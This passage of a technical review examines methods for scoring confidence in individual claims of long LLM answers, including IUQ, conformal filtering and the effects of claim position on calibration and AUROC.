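Their method, trainable attention-based dependency, applies the law of total probability to tokens:

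$$p_i = a_i\,p_{i-1} + g_i\,(1-p_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that token $i$ is right, and $a_i$ is the probability the language model gave it. The unknown $g_i$ is the chance that token $i$ is right if the previous token is wrong. A regression model predicts $g_i$ from $a_i$, $p_{i-1}$ and the attention between the two tokens in every layer. This model can be linear, so it adds little to the time needed to generate the answer.

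To train it, Vazhentsev and colleagues have the language model respond to prompts that come with reference answers. Under the stricter of two rules, a token's true probability is 1 if it appears in the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The other rule also takes account of how similar the two whole answers are. They then rearrange the equation to find the value that $g_i$ should have had:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i - a_i\,p_{i-1}}{1-p_{i-1}}$$

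These targets are crude. A word such as "the" can count as correct just because the reference answer contains it somewhere. Under the strict rule, the formula also divides by zero whenever the previous token appears in the reference, so an implementation has to handle that case. The other rule can make $g_i$ negative, which is impossible for a probability. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.2, a token that appears in the reference gets 0.6 and one that doesn't gets 0.2. When a token in the reference is followed by one that isn't, and the language model gave the second token a probability of 0.9, $g_i$ is −0.85. It is therefore better to understand $g_i$ as a learned correction than as the probability in the derivation.

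The derivation also treats $a_i$ as the probability that a token is correct, given that the previous token is correct. But the language model computes $a_i$ from the text it has written, including any errors, so the learned correction must also compensate for this difference.

Another simplification is that each token depends only on the one before it. In support of this, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Gemma 7b's attention was highest on the previous token 76% of the time. Yet "architect" may come a hundred tokens before the award, and doubt about that word would have to pass through every token in between, including many unrelated to Byrne's career. In the 2025 version, the regression model also receives uncertainty scores calculated for earlier tokens. The researchers train it in two stages, presumably because those scores don't exist until an initial model has produced them.

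Both versions report substantial improvements over other methods, on nine datasets in 2024 and ten in 2025, with three language models each time. The task was selective generation, in which a system decides whether to reject a whole answer. The datasets in the 2024 version included news summaries, medical questions and short trivia questions. These results are good evidence that the correction helps to identify poor answers, but not that it can find the false claims in a biography.

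### Removing dependent claims together

A system can delete claims whose confidence scores fall below a cut-off before anyone reads the answer. Conformal filtering chooses this cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Researchers take a set of answers whose claims they have checked and find the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim from each answer. They then pick a cut-off high enough for, say, 90% of those answers. If new prompts resemble the ones in the set, about 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims.

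Jiang and colleagues describe this option for their own system, which collects claims from several sampled answers, drops those with low scores and has a model combine the rest into a new answer. When 95% of the claims it kept were true, it kept 70% more true claims than the methods they compared it with.

Ordinary conformal filtering evaluates each claim separately, so it can delete a premise and keep a claim that depends on it. Suppose "Byrne is an architect" scores 0.4 and "He won an architecture award" scores 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, the reader would see the claim about the award but not the claim that led the model to mention it.

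A 2025 proposal called coherent factuality addresses this with a graph that links each claim to the claims that depend on it. The filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on, so removing "architect" would also remove the claim about the award. The cut-off applies to connected sets of claims, and the guarantee covers whether each remaining step is correct given the steps before it.

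The idea came from work on mathematical reasoning, where one step often follows from another. It suits biographies less well. Being an architect doesn't imply winning an award, and a person can win an architecture award without being an architect. A system would have to decide how strong the link between two claims must be before deleting both, and it could delete a true claim because of a mistaken link.

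The graph also doesn't help if the false premise has a high score. When every sampled biography contains the same mistake, "architect" passes the cut-off, and the claim about the award may pass too. The guarantee can still hold because such mistakes also occur in the checked answers and raise the cut-off, but a higher cut-off removes more true claims.

### Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification

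Fan and colleagues combine sampling agreement with separate questions and a penalty that carries doubt forward. Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), works in the following way:

1. The model writes five answers to the prompt and splits each one into claims.
2. It writes up to three questions about each claim and gives three replies to each question. It sees the original request when it replies, but not the long answer.
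3. It compares the replies with the claim and with all the claims before it, and estimates what percentage of this text contradicts the replies.

If $X_q$ is the contradiction for question $q$, as a share between 0 and 1, and claim $c_i$ has $n$ questions, its faithfulness is

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} X_q$$

Faithfulness here means agreement between a claim and the model's separate replies, which differs from faithfulness to a source document. In the example about Byrne's profession, the model rated its two "civil engineer" replies as fully contradictory and its "architect" reply as half contradictory. The average is 0.83, so "architect" has a faithfulness of 0.17. (The half is odd, because that reply agrees with the claim that he is an architect. The model's ratings clearly contain some noise.)

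The President's Award has a faithfulness of 0.72, although none of the three replies mentioned it. Byrne could have won several awards, so naming a different one doesn't contradict the claim. The check is much better at catching errors about things a person has only one of, such as a birthplace. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely on sampling agreement, which was only 0.20, to identify the award as doubtful.

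The method then carries doubt forward. Each claim gets a weight that adds up its own unfaithfulness and that of the earlier claims, with less from claims further back:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the influence fades. If it halves with each claim, the award, which is the ninth claim, has a weight of about 0.90. The award itself contributes 0.28 of this, and the two or three claims before it contribute most of the rest. The false opening claim, "architect", adds only about 0.003, so almost none of its penalty reaches the award, although Fan and colleagues say that the penalty reaches every later claim. With a slower decay, more of the penalty would reach the award, but so would more doubt from unrelated claims.

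Their final formula is

$$U(c_i) = S(c_i)\,W(c_i)$$

where $U$ is uncertainty. As printed, this can't be what they intended, because it makes uncertainty rise with agreement. A claim that all five answers supported would be five times as uncertain as one with the same weight that appeared in a single answer. In the Byrne example, with influence halving at each claim, "architect" would get 0.50 and the award 0.18, even though Fan and colleagues treat the award's low agreement as a sign of doubt. The method also ranks claims better than agreement alone, which would be surprising if agreement counted against a claim.

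The intended formula affects which errors the method can catch. One obvious correction is $(1-S)W$, but this is zero whenever all the samples agree, whatever the separate replies were. The method would then miss a shared first error, the problem it is supposed to solve. Using $S/(1+W)$ as the confidence would avoid this. If all five samples contained "architect" and its weight was 0.83, its confidence would be 0.55 instead of 1. Fan and colleagues' released code should show which formula produced their results.

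### How much the dependence adds

Fan and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 50 people from FActScore and on 50 prompts from LongFact, which covers subjects such as the Watts riots and the Kepler space telescope. They used GPT-4o and five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o also labelled the claims as correct or incorrect, based on Wikipedia. The table shows the average AUROC. (The figures for Claim-Conditioned Probability, the conditional score described earlier, leave out GPT-4o.)

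| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Entropy of the separate replies | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The apparently poor entropy result isn't a fair test of isolated confidence, because this score measures how unsure the model was of the words in its replies. Like semantic entropy, it doesn't show whether the replies support the claim. Fan and colleagues don't report results for the share of replies that support it.

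Sampling agreement alone accounts for most of the full method's performance. IUQ adds about 3 points on biographies and 2 on LongFact. The improvement on biographies ranged from 1.6 points for GPT-4o to 4.7 for Gemma-3. For GPT-4o, closeness centrality did just as well as IUQ. GPT-4o's separate replies rarely contradicted its biographies (its average faithfulness was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for Gemma-3), so the questions revealed less. The gain may be even smaller for newer models if their replies are more consistent.

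Fan and colleagues tried different versions of the weight on four of the models to see whether carrying doubt forward helps. The first row below shows the average for sampling agreement on the same four models.

| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement alone | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| With questions, no doubt carried forward | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| With questions, influence fading exponentially | 0.856 | 0.738 |
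| With questions, influence fading linearly | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| With questions, influence never fading | 0.812 | 0.727 |

More than three-quarters of the improvement comes from asking the questions. Carrying doubt forward adds only 0.5 to 0.7 points, and on biographies nearly all of that comes from Gemma-3. Differences this small could be due to chance, because each set has 50 topics and claims about the same topic are likely to be right or wrong together.

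Some of the gain could also come from a side effect of the formula. The first claim's weight contains only its own unfaithfulness, while the weights of later claims also include terms for the claims before them. If every claim were equally unfaithful and influence halved with each step back, the weights would rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approach 2. The formula therefore favours early claims, which tend to be more accurate anyway. Dividing each weight by the sum of its decay factors would remove this advantage and show whether the doubt about particular earlier claims was useful.

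On biographies, the version in which influence never fades did worse than sampling agreement alone. It exaggerates the advantage of early claims and counts every earlier contradiction fully against every later claim, even unrelated ones. This result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most errors in GPT-4o's biographies had little connection with errors more than one claim away. The result doesn't rule out a few strong connections, such as the one between a profession and an award, because none of these versions identifies which claims depend on which.

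Fan and colleagues also tested whether the preceding text matters by comparing the replies with the claims after the one in question instead of those before it. The average AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.846 on biographies and from 0.740 to 0.731 on LongFact. They conclude that the direction of the comparison is essential. But this version kept almost half of the improvement over sampling agreement, so contradictions with later claims are informative too.

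The reversed version changes the direction, but it also leaves out the claim itself. The original compares the replies with both the earlier claims and the claim being checked. For Byrne's profession, the reversed version would check "civil engineer" against his firm and awards but not against "architect". Losing that comparison could explain the whole drop. Testing a version that compares the replies with the claim alone would show whether the earlier claims add anything.

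The AUROC figures also appear to pool claims from different topics, so they don't show how well these methods find false claims within one answer.

IUQ also uses about 47% more tokens than closeness centrality, according to Fan and colleagues. However, their baseline includes checking the claims against Wikipedia, which is necessary for the experiment but not for using the method. Without that step, the questions, replies and comparisons add about 81%. The same number of tokens would be enough to check each claim against roughly nine sampled answers instead of five. Fan and colleagues found that more samples improve agreement scores, so a fair comparison would let both methods use the same number of tokens.

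## How a claim's position affects the quality of its confidence score

A confidence score that works well at the start of an answer may work less well at the end. As the answer goes on, average confidence could rise or fall, calibration could improve or worsen, and the scores could get better or worse at ranking true claims above false ones. Any of these can change without the others. For example, if average confidence stays at 0.9 while the share of true claims falls from 90% to 70%, calibration gets worse, but the scores may rank true claims above false ones equally well in each part of the answer.

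### Average confidence from start to finish

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested five ways of scoring claims in long answers from open models in the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The prompts asked for biographies, answers to LongFact questions, and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about. To see how confidence changed, the researchers split each answer's claims, in order, into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

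How confidence changed over the answer depended on the type of score. When the researchers asked the model about each claim, its confidence fell as the answer went on. Scores from sampling new answers were lowest in the middle. The paper also cites earlier work in which token probabilities rose during long answers. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model becomes more or less confident as it writes without saying how its confidence was measured.

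The researchers think the dip in the middle occurs because answers often open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which new samples tend to repeat. The middle contains more details, and each sample may include different ones. This would lower ordinary sampling agreement, which counts a sample against a claim if the sample omits it.

This explanation works less well for the paper's other sampling score, which ignores answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose three of ten new answers support a claim, one contradicts it and six leave it out. Sampling agreement is 0.30, but the other score is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If this score also dips in the middle, as the paper reports for sampling methods in general, the samples must contradict each other more often there too. Omissions do carry useful information. On biographies from Llama-3-8B, sampling agreement had an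 AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the score that ignores omissions.

Later claims should get lower confidence scores if they are less accurate, so falling confidence isn't necessarily a fault. But average confidence alone can't show whether confidence fell by the right amount, or whether it fell more for false claims than for true ones.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also comes close to directly comparing confidence in a claim with and without the answer as context. On three small models and three sets of prompts, adding context raised AUROC in seven of nine cases, by up to 8.7 points, and made no difference in the other two. This somewhat supports conditional confidence, but the paper describes the context as either the passage containing the claim or the prompt that produced it, so the gain may come only from making clear who or what the claim is about. The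 AUROC figures also combine claims from all positions, so they don't show whether context helps less near the end of an answer, where the context may contain more errors.

### Calibration from start to finish

Amit and colleagues measured calibration by position on their tasks with exact answers. When they used each unit's average token probability as its confidence, expected calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end.

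Overconfidence can grow even if the scores don't change. If average confidence stayed at 0.9 while accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, the gap between them would grow from 0.2 to 0.5. The effect would be much smaller in GPT-4o's biographies, where accuracy fell only from about 97% in the first sentence to 91% in later sentences. A constant confidence of 0.97 would be about 0.06 too high for the later claims.

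A common remedy is to recalibrate the scores using answers that someone has already checked. The binned version groups units with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of units in that group that were correct. This version produced the opposite pattern, with calibration error that started large but dropped quickly and stayed low for most of the answer.

A likely reason is that the recalibration ignored position. Suppose claims with a raw score of 0.9 are correct 80% of the time at the start of an answer but only 50% of the time later. Most claims come later, so the recalibrated score might be 0.55. That is nearly right for most of the answer but much too low at the start. Recalibrating early and late claims separately would reduce this problem.

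Binned recalibration also made ranking worse, probably in part because it gives every unit in a group the same score. A method can therefore improve the match between confidence and accuracy while making errors harder to find.

### The first token of a false phrase

Position also matters within a single error. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the hallucinated phrases. Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 generated the answers, in tasks such as summarising a text and answering questions. Each model produced between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated phrases, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

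Snel and Oh ran the answers through the models again to recover their token probabilities. They then grouped the tokens in false phrases by their position in the phrase and measured how well each group could be distinguished from tokens outside the false phrases. With entropy or perplexity as the signal, AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token in all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

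This fits how a model generates text. Its uncertainty is highest when it has to choose between several names or dates. Once it has written the first part of a wrong name, the rest is often easy to predict, as with Gemma's answer that began with "Spanish".

The pattern affects any method that combines token probabilities into a score for a whole claim. In the made-up example below, the false phrase has seven tokens, the first with a probability of 0.20 and the other six with 0.95. Every token in the true phrases has a probability of 0.85.

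| Way of combining the probabilities | False phrase, 7 tokens | True phrase, 7 tokens | True phrase, 14 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The average barely reflects the error because six confident tokens outweigh the doubtful one. The product reflects it more clearly but also falls with length, so the longer true phrase scores lower than the false one. The lowest probability works best here, though in real text a long true phrase is more likely to include an unusual word, which could lower its score.

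Amit and colleagues found something similar when they compared ways of combining token probabilities. The sum of the log-probabilities, which puts units in the same order as the product, was best for ranking. For calibration, the highest token probability in the unit was slightly better than the other methods, and the sum was not among the best. The best score for finding errors therefore isn't necessarily the best one to show users as a percentage.

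The AUROC of 0.8 may overstate how well the first token reveals an error, because the start of a true name is also harder to predict than the rest of it. In "Trinity College", for example, "Trinity" is probably harder to predict than "College", whether or not the person went there. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false phrases with all kinds of other tokens, including the easily predicted endings of true names. They also checked whether accurate text showed a similar pattern, but they grouped those tokens by their place in a stretch of accurate text, not in a name or date. Comparing the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true names would be fairer.

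The result also varied a great deal between responses. Snel and Oh calculated AUROC across the whole collection and within each response. The averages were similar, but the first token stood out much less in some responses.

Snel and Oh also grouped the false phrases by whether they came first, second or later in the response, and they report that this pattern among tokens holds across the groups. A false claim can therefore start with an uncertain token even when it isn't the first in the answer, as the name of Rory Byrne's award may have done. However, Snel and Oh didn't determine whether the later errors depended on the earlier ones, so their results may be weak evidence about snowballed hallucinations in particular.

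### Single units, whole lines and reasoning

Amit and colleagues found low within-answer AUROCs (0.45 to 0.7 for many models) when they scored single units. They got better results by scoring whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. But they pooled many answers to compare lines with units, so the improvement doesn't show that the scores can distinguish wrong lines from correct ones within a given answer.

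The gap between lines and units was fairly small for the DNA task and much larger when models had to list every word of a certain kind in a passage. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching by position may explain part of this. After a model omits one word, the words that follow count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly and had good reason to be confident. This makes the scores look worse mainly later in the answer, where omissions have had more chance to shift the list.

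Reasoning made the models more accurate but their confidence scores less useful for ranking. The researchers compared ordinary models with otherwise identical ones trained in reasoning, and also tried asking ordinary models to think step by step. In the main text, they report that precision rose by 78.2% and AUROC fell by 23.3%. Their appendix gives much smaller median falls in AUROC, of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompting and 11.6% for both together. These are relative changes, so a 5% fall would take an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.67, and a 23.3% fall would take it to about 0.54. Reasoning seems to lower AUROC, but it is less clear by how much.

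One possible reason is that the reasoning becomes part of the preceding text. Amit and colleagues measured confidence only in the final answer. If a model has already worked out a number in its reasoning, it may copy that number into the answer with high confidence, whether the number is right or wrong. Any doubt would appear earlier, when the model calculated the number. This would also change the effect of position, because even the first claim of the final answer would follow a long text the model had written. Scoring each number where it first appears in the reasoning would test this explanation.

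Calibration improved with reasoning, but Amit and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy. Once they allowed for accuracy, reasoning made no significant difference. Ranking is poor overall in their results, but they don't appear to break down AUROC by position for any of these comparisons, so we can't tell whether it gets worse through an answer.

### Using the sentences that come later

Most confidence methods use only the claim and the text before it. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) tested whether the text after a claim can also help. A model reads the answer up to and including the sentence being checked, then writes several possible next sentences. A detector then judges the original sentence with those continuations in its prompt. The model that writes the continuations doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on text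 from an unknown source.

The researchers added four sampled next sentences to each of three existing methods. One method asks the detector directly whether the sentence is accurate. SelfCheckGPT compares the sentence with several new answers, and the self-contradiction method compares it with new versions of itself. The table gives the average AUROC over six datasets, without and with the sampled next sentences.

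| Detector | Direct question | SelfCheckGPT | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 / 71.1 | 73.5 / 74.8 | 65.7 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.9 / 63.2 | 69.4 / 72.4 | 65.4 / 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 / 69.4 | 66.7 / 67.3 | 54.9 / 60.8 |

On individual datasets, the continuations raised AUROC in 50 of 54 comparisons. Sampling more continuations generally helped further, as did looking several sentences ahead. Fan and colleagues similarly found that comparing a model's separate replies with later claims still outperformed sampling agreement.

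Part of the gain for the direct question may come simply from averaging. Without continuations, the detector gives a single yes or no, so most claims get one of two scores. With four continuations, the method averages several judgments, which can separate claims that would otherwise tie. SelfCheckGPT already averages four judgments, and its gains were mostly smaller, at 0.6 to 3.0 points.

Snowballing motivated the paper. In its data, false sentences were more likely than true ones to be followed by false sentences, and the continuations helped most when they and the sentence they followed were both true or both false. The researchers say this correlation doesn't establish causation.

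Results on one dataset also suggest that the method can work without snowballing. The dataset contains separate true and false statements with no surrounding answer, yet continuations still raised the AUROC of the direct question by 1.3 to 3.1 points. They may have helped just by giving the detector related facts.

If an error snowballs, the later text could mislead a detector. After writing "Rory Byrne is an Irish architect", a model might list his buildings. A detector that recognised that the buildings were invented could use them as evidence against the first claim, but one that checked only whether the claims agreed would rate the biography as consistent.

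### How position can inflate or hide ranking

A confidence score can appear to identify false claims when it only reflects where they tend to occur. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 early claims, of which 5 are false, and 100 late claims, of which 25 are false. Suppose also that a score gives every early claim 0.95 and every late claim 0.75, based only on position.

There are 170 true claims and 30 false ones, which makes 5,100 pairs of a true claim and a false one. The score orders a pair correctly when the true claim is early and the false one is late, which happens in 95 × 25 = 2,375 pairs. It gets the order wrong in 75 × 5 = 375 pairs. The two claims have the same score in the other 2,350, and each tie counts as half. This gives

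$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2375 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2350}{5100} \approx 0.70$$

The score is also perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the early claims and 75% of the late ones are true. Yet its AUROC is only 0.5 within each group. An editor could use it to decide to start with the second half of the answer, but not to choose which claims to check there. For comparison, Claim-Conditioned Probability had a pooled AUROC of 0.66 on biographies from Mistral 7b. That result doesn't show that the method's scores came from position, but it can't rule that out either.

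The size of the problem depends on how much the error rate changes with position. With error rates of 8% and 10%, the same kind of score would have an AUROC of only 0.53. Position could therefore inflate results only slightly for GPT-4o's biographies, where accuracy was fairly steady after the opening, but a lot for a task like copying DNA, where accuracy falls steeply.

Position can also make a good score look useless. Take the same 200 claims, but suppose that confidence rises through the answer, as some researchers have found with token probabilities:

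| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Among early claims, every true one scores higher than every false one, and the same holds among late claims. But early true claims score lower than late false ones, so 2,375 of the 5,100 pairs of one true and one false claim are in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.53, barely better than guessing.

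Answer length causes a similar problem in short question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of length could match or beat more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. This was partly because a common method labels answers as correct by counting the words they share with a reference answer, and length affects that score too. When the researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge correctness instead, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral's answers to one set of questions fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

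The labels in long answers could have a bias towards early claims like the one Saito and colleagues found in caption checkers. If confidence scores also tend to be higher at the start, the scores and labels will agree more often than they should, and the AUROC will be too high.

### Comparing claims at the same position

The remedy is to compare true and false claims only when they come from about the same part of an answer. If $A_b$ is the AUROC among claims in position group $b$, and that group has $n_b^+$ true claims and $n_b^-$ false ones, the position-matched AUROC is

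$$\frac{\sum_b n_b^+\, n_b^-\, A_b}{\sum_b n_b^+\, n_b^-}$$

This gives 0.5 for the score that depends only on whether a claim comes early or late, and 1 for the score in the table. Reporting each $A_b$ separately would also show whether ranking gets worse as the answer goes on, which the combined figure doesn't show.

Matching true and false claims by position doesn't remove differences between famous and obscure subjects. Within-answer AUROC removes those differences but not the effect of position. If each answer had ten early and ten late claims with the error rates above, a score based only on whether a claim is early or late would still have a within-answer AUROC of about 0.7. Amit and colleagues report within-answer results, as do Snel and Oh, but neither study also matches true and false items by position.

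A stricter test would compare each false claim only with true claims close to it in the same answer. This would not need a large dataset. The biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study had about 60 claims each, and roughly one in ten was false. Pairing each false claim with the true ones up to three places before or after it would give more than 5,000 pairs from 183 biographies. Neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same part of a person's life, so this comparison would reduce the effect of some topics being harder than others.

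A claim's position could also help explain why some methods work. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that combining sampling agreement with the model's own rating of each claim improved ranking. On Llama-3-8B's descriptions of subjects from chatbot conversations, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 separately, and 0.87 as a weighted average. The researchers argue that the scores capture different aspects of uncertainty. But the scores also change differently through an answer, so their average might follow the error rate by position better than either does alone. If the gain remained when only neighbouring claims were compared, position would not explain it.

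A claim's position can still help someone decide what to check. If late claims are false five times as often as early ones, an editor with limited time should start with the late ones. But finding a claim's position takes almost no computation, so a confidence method that needs dozens of extra samples should do better than position alone.
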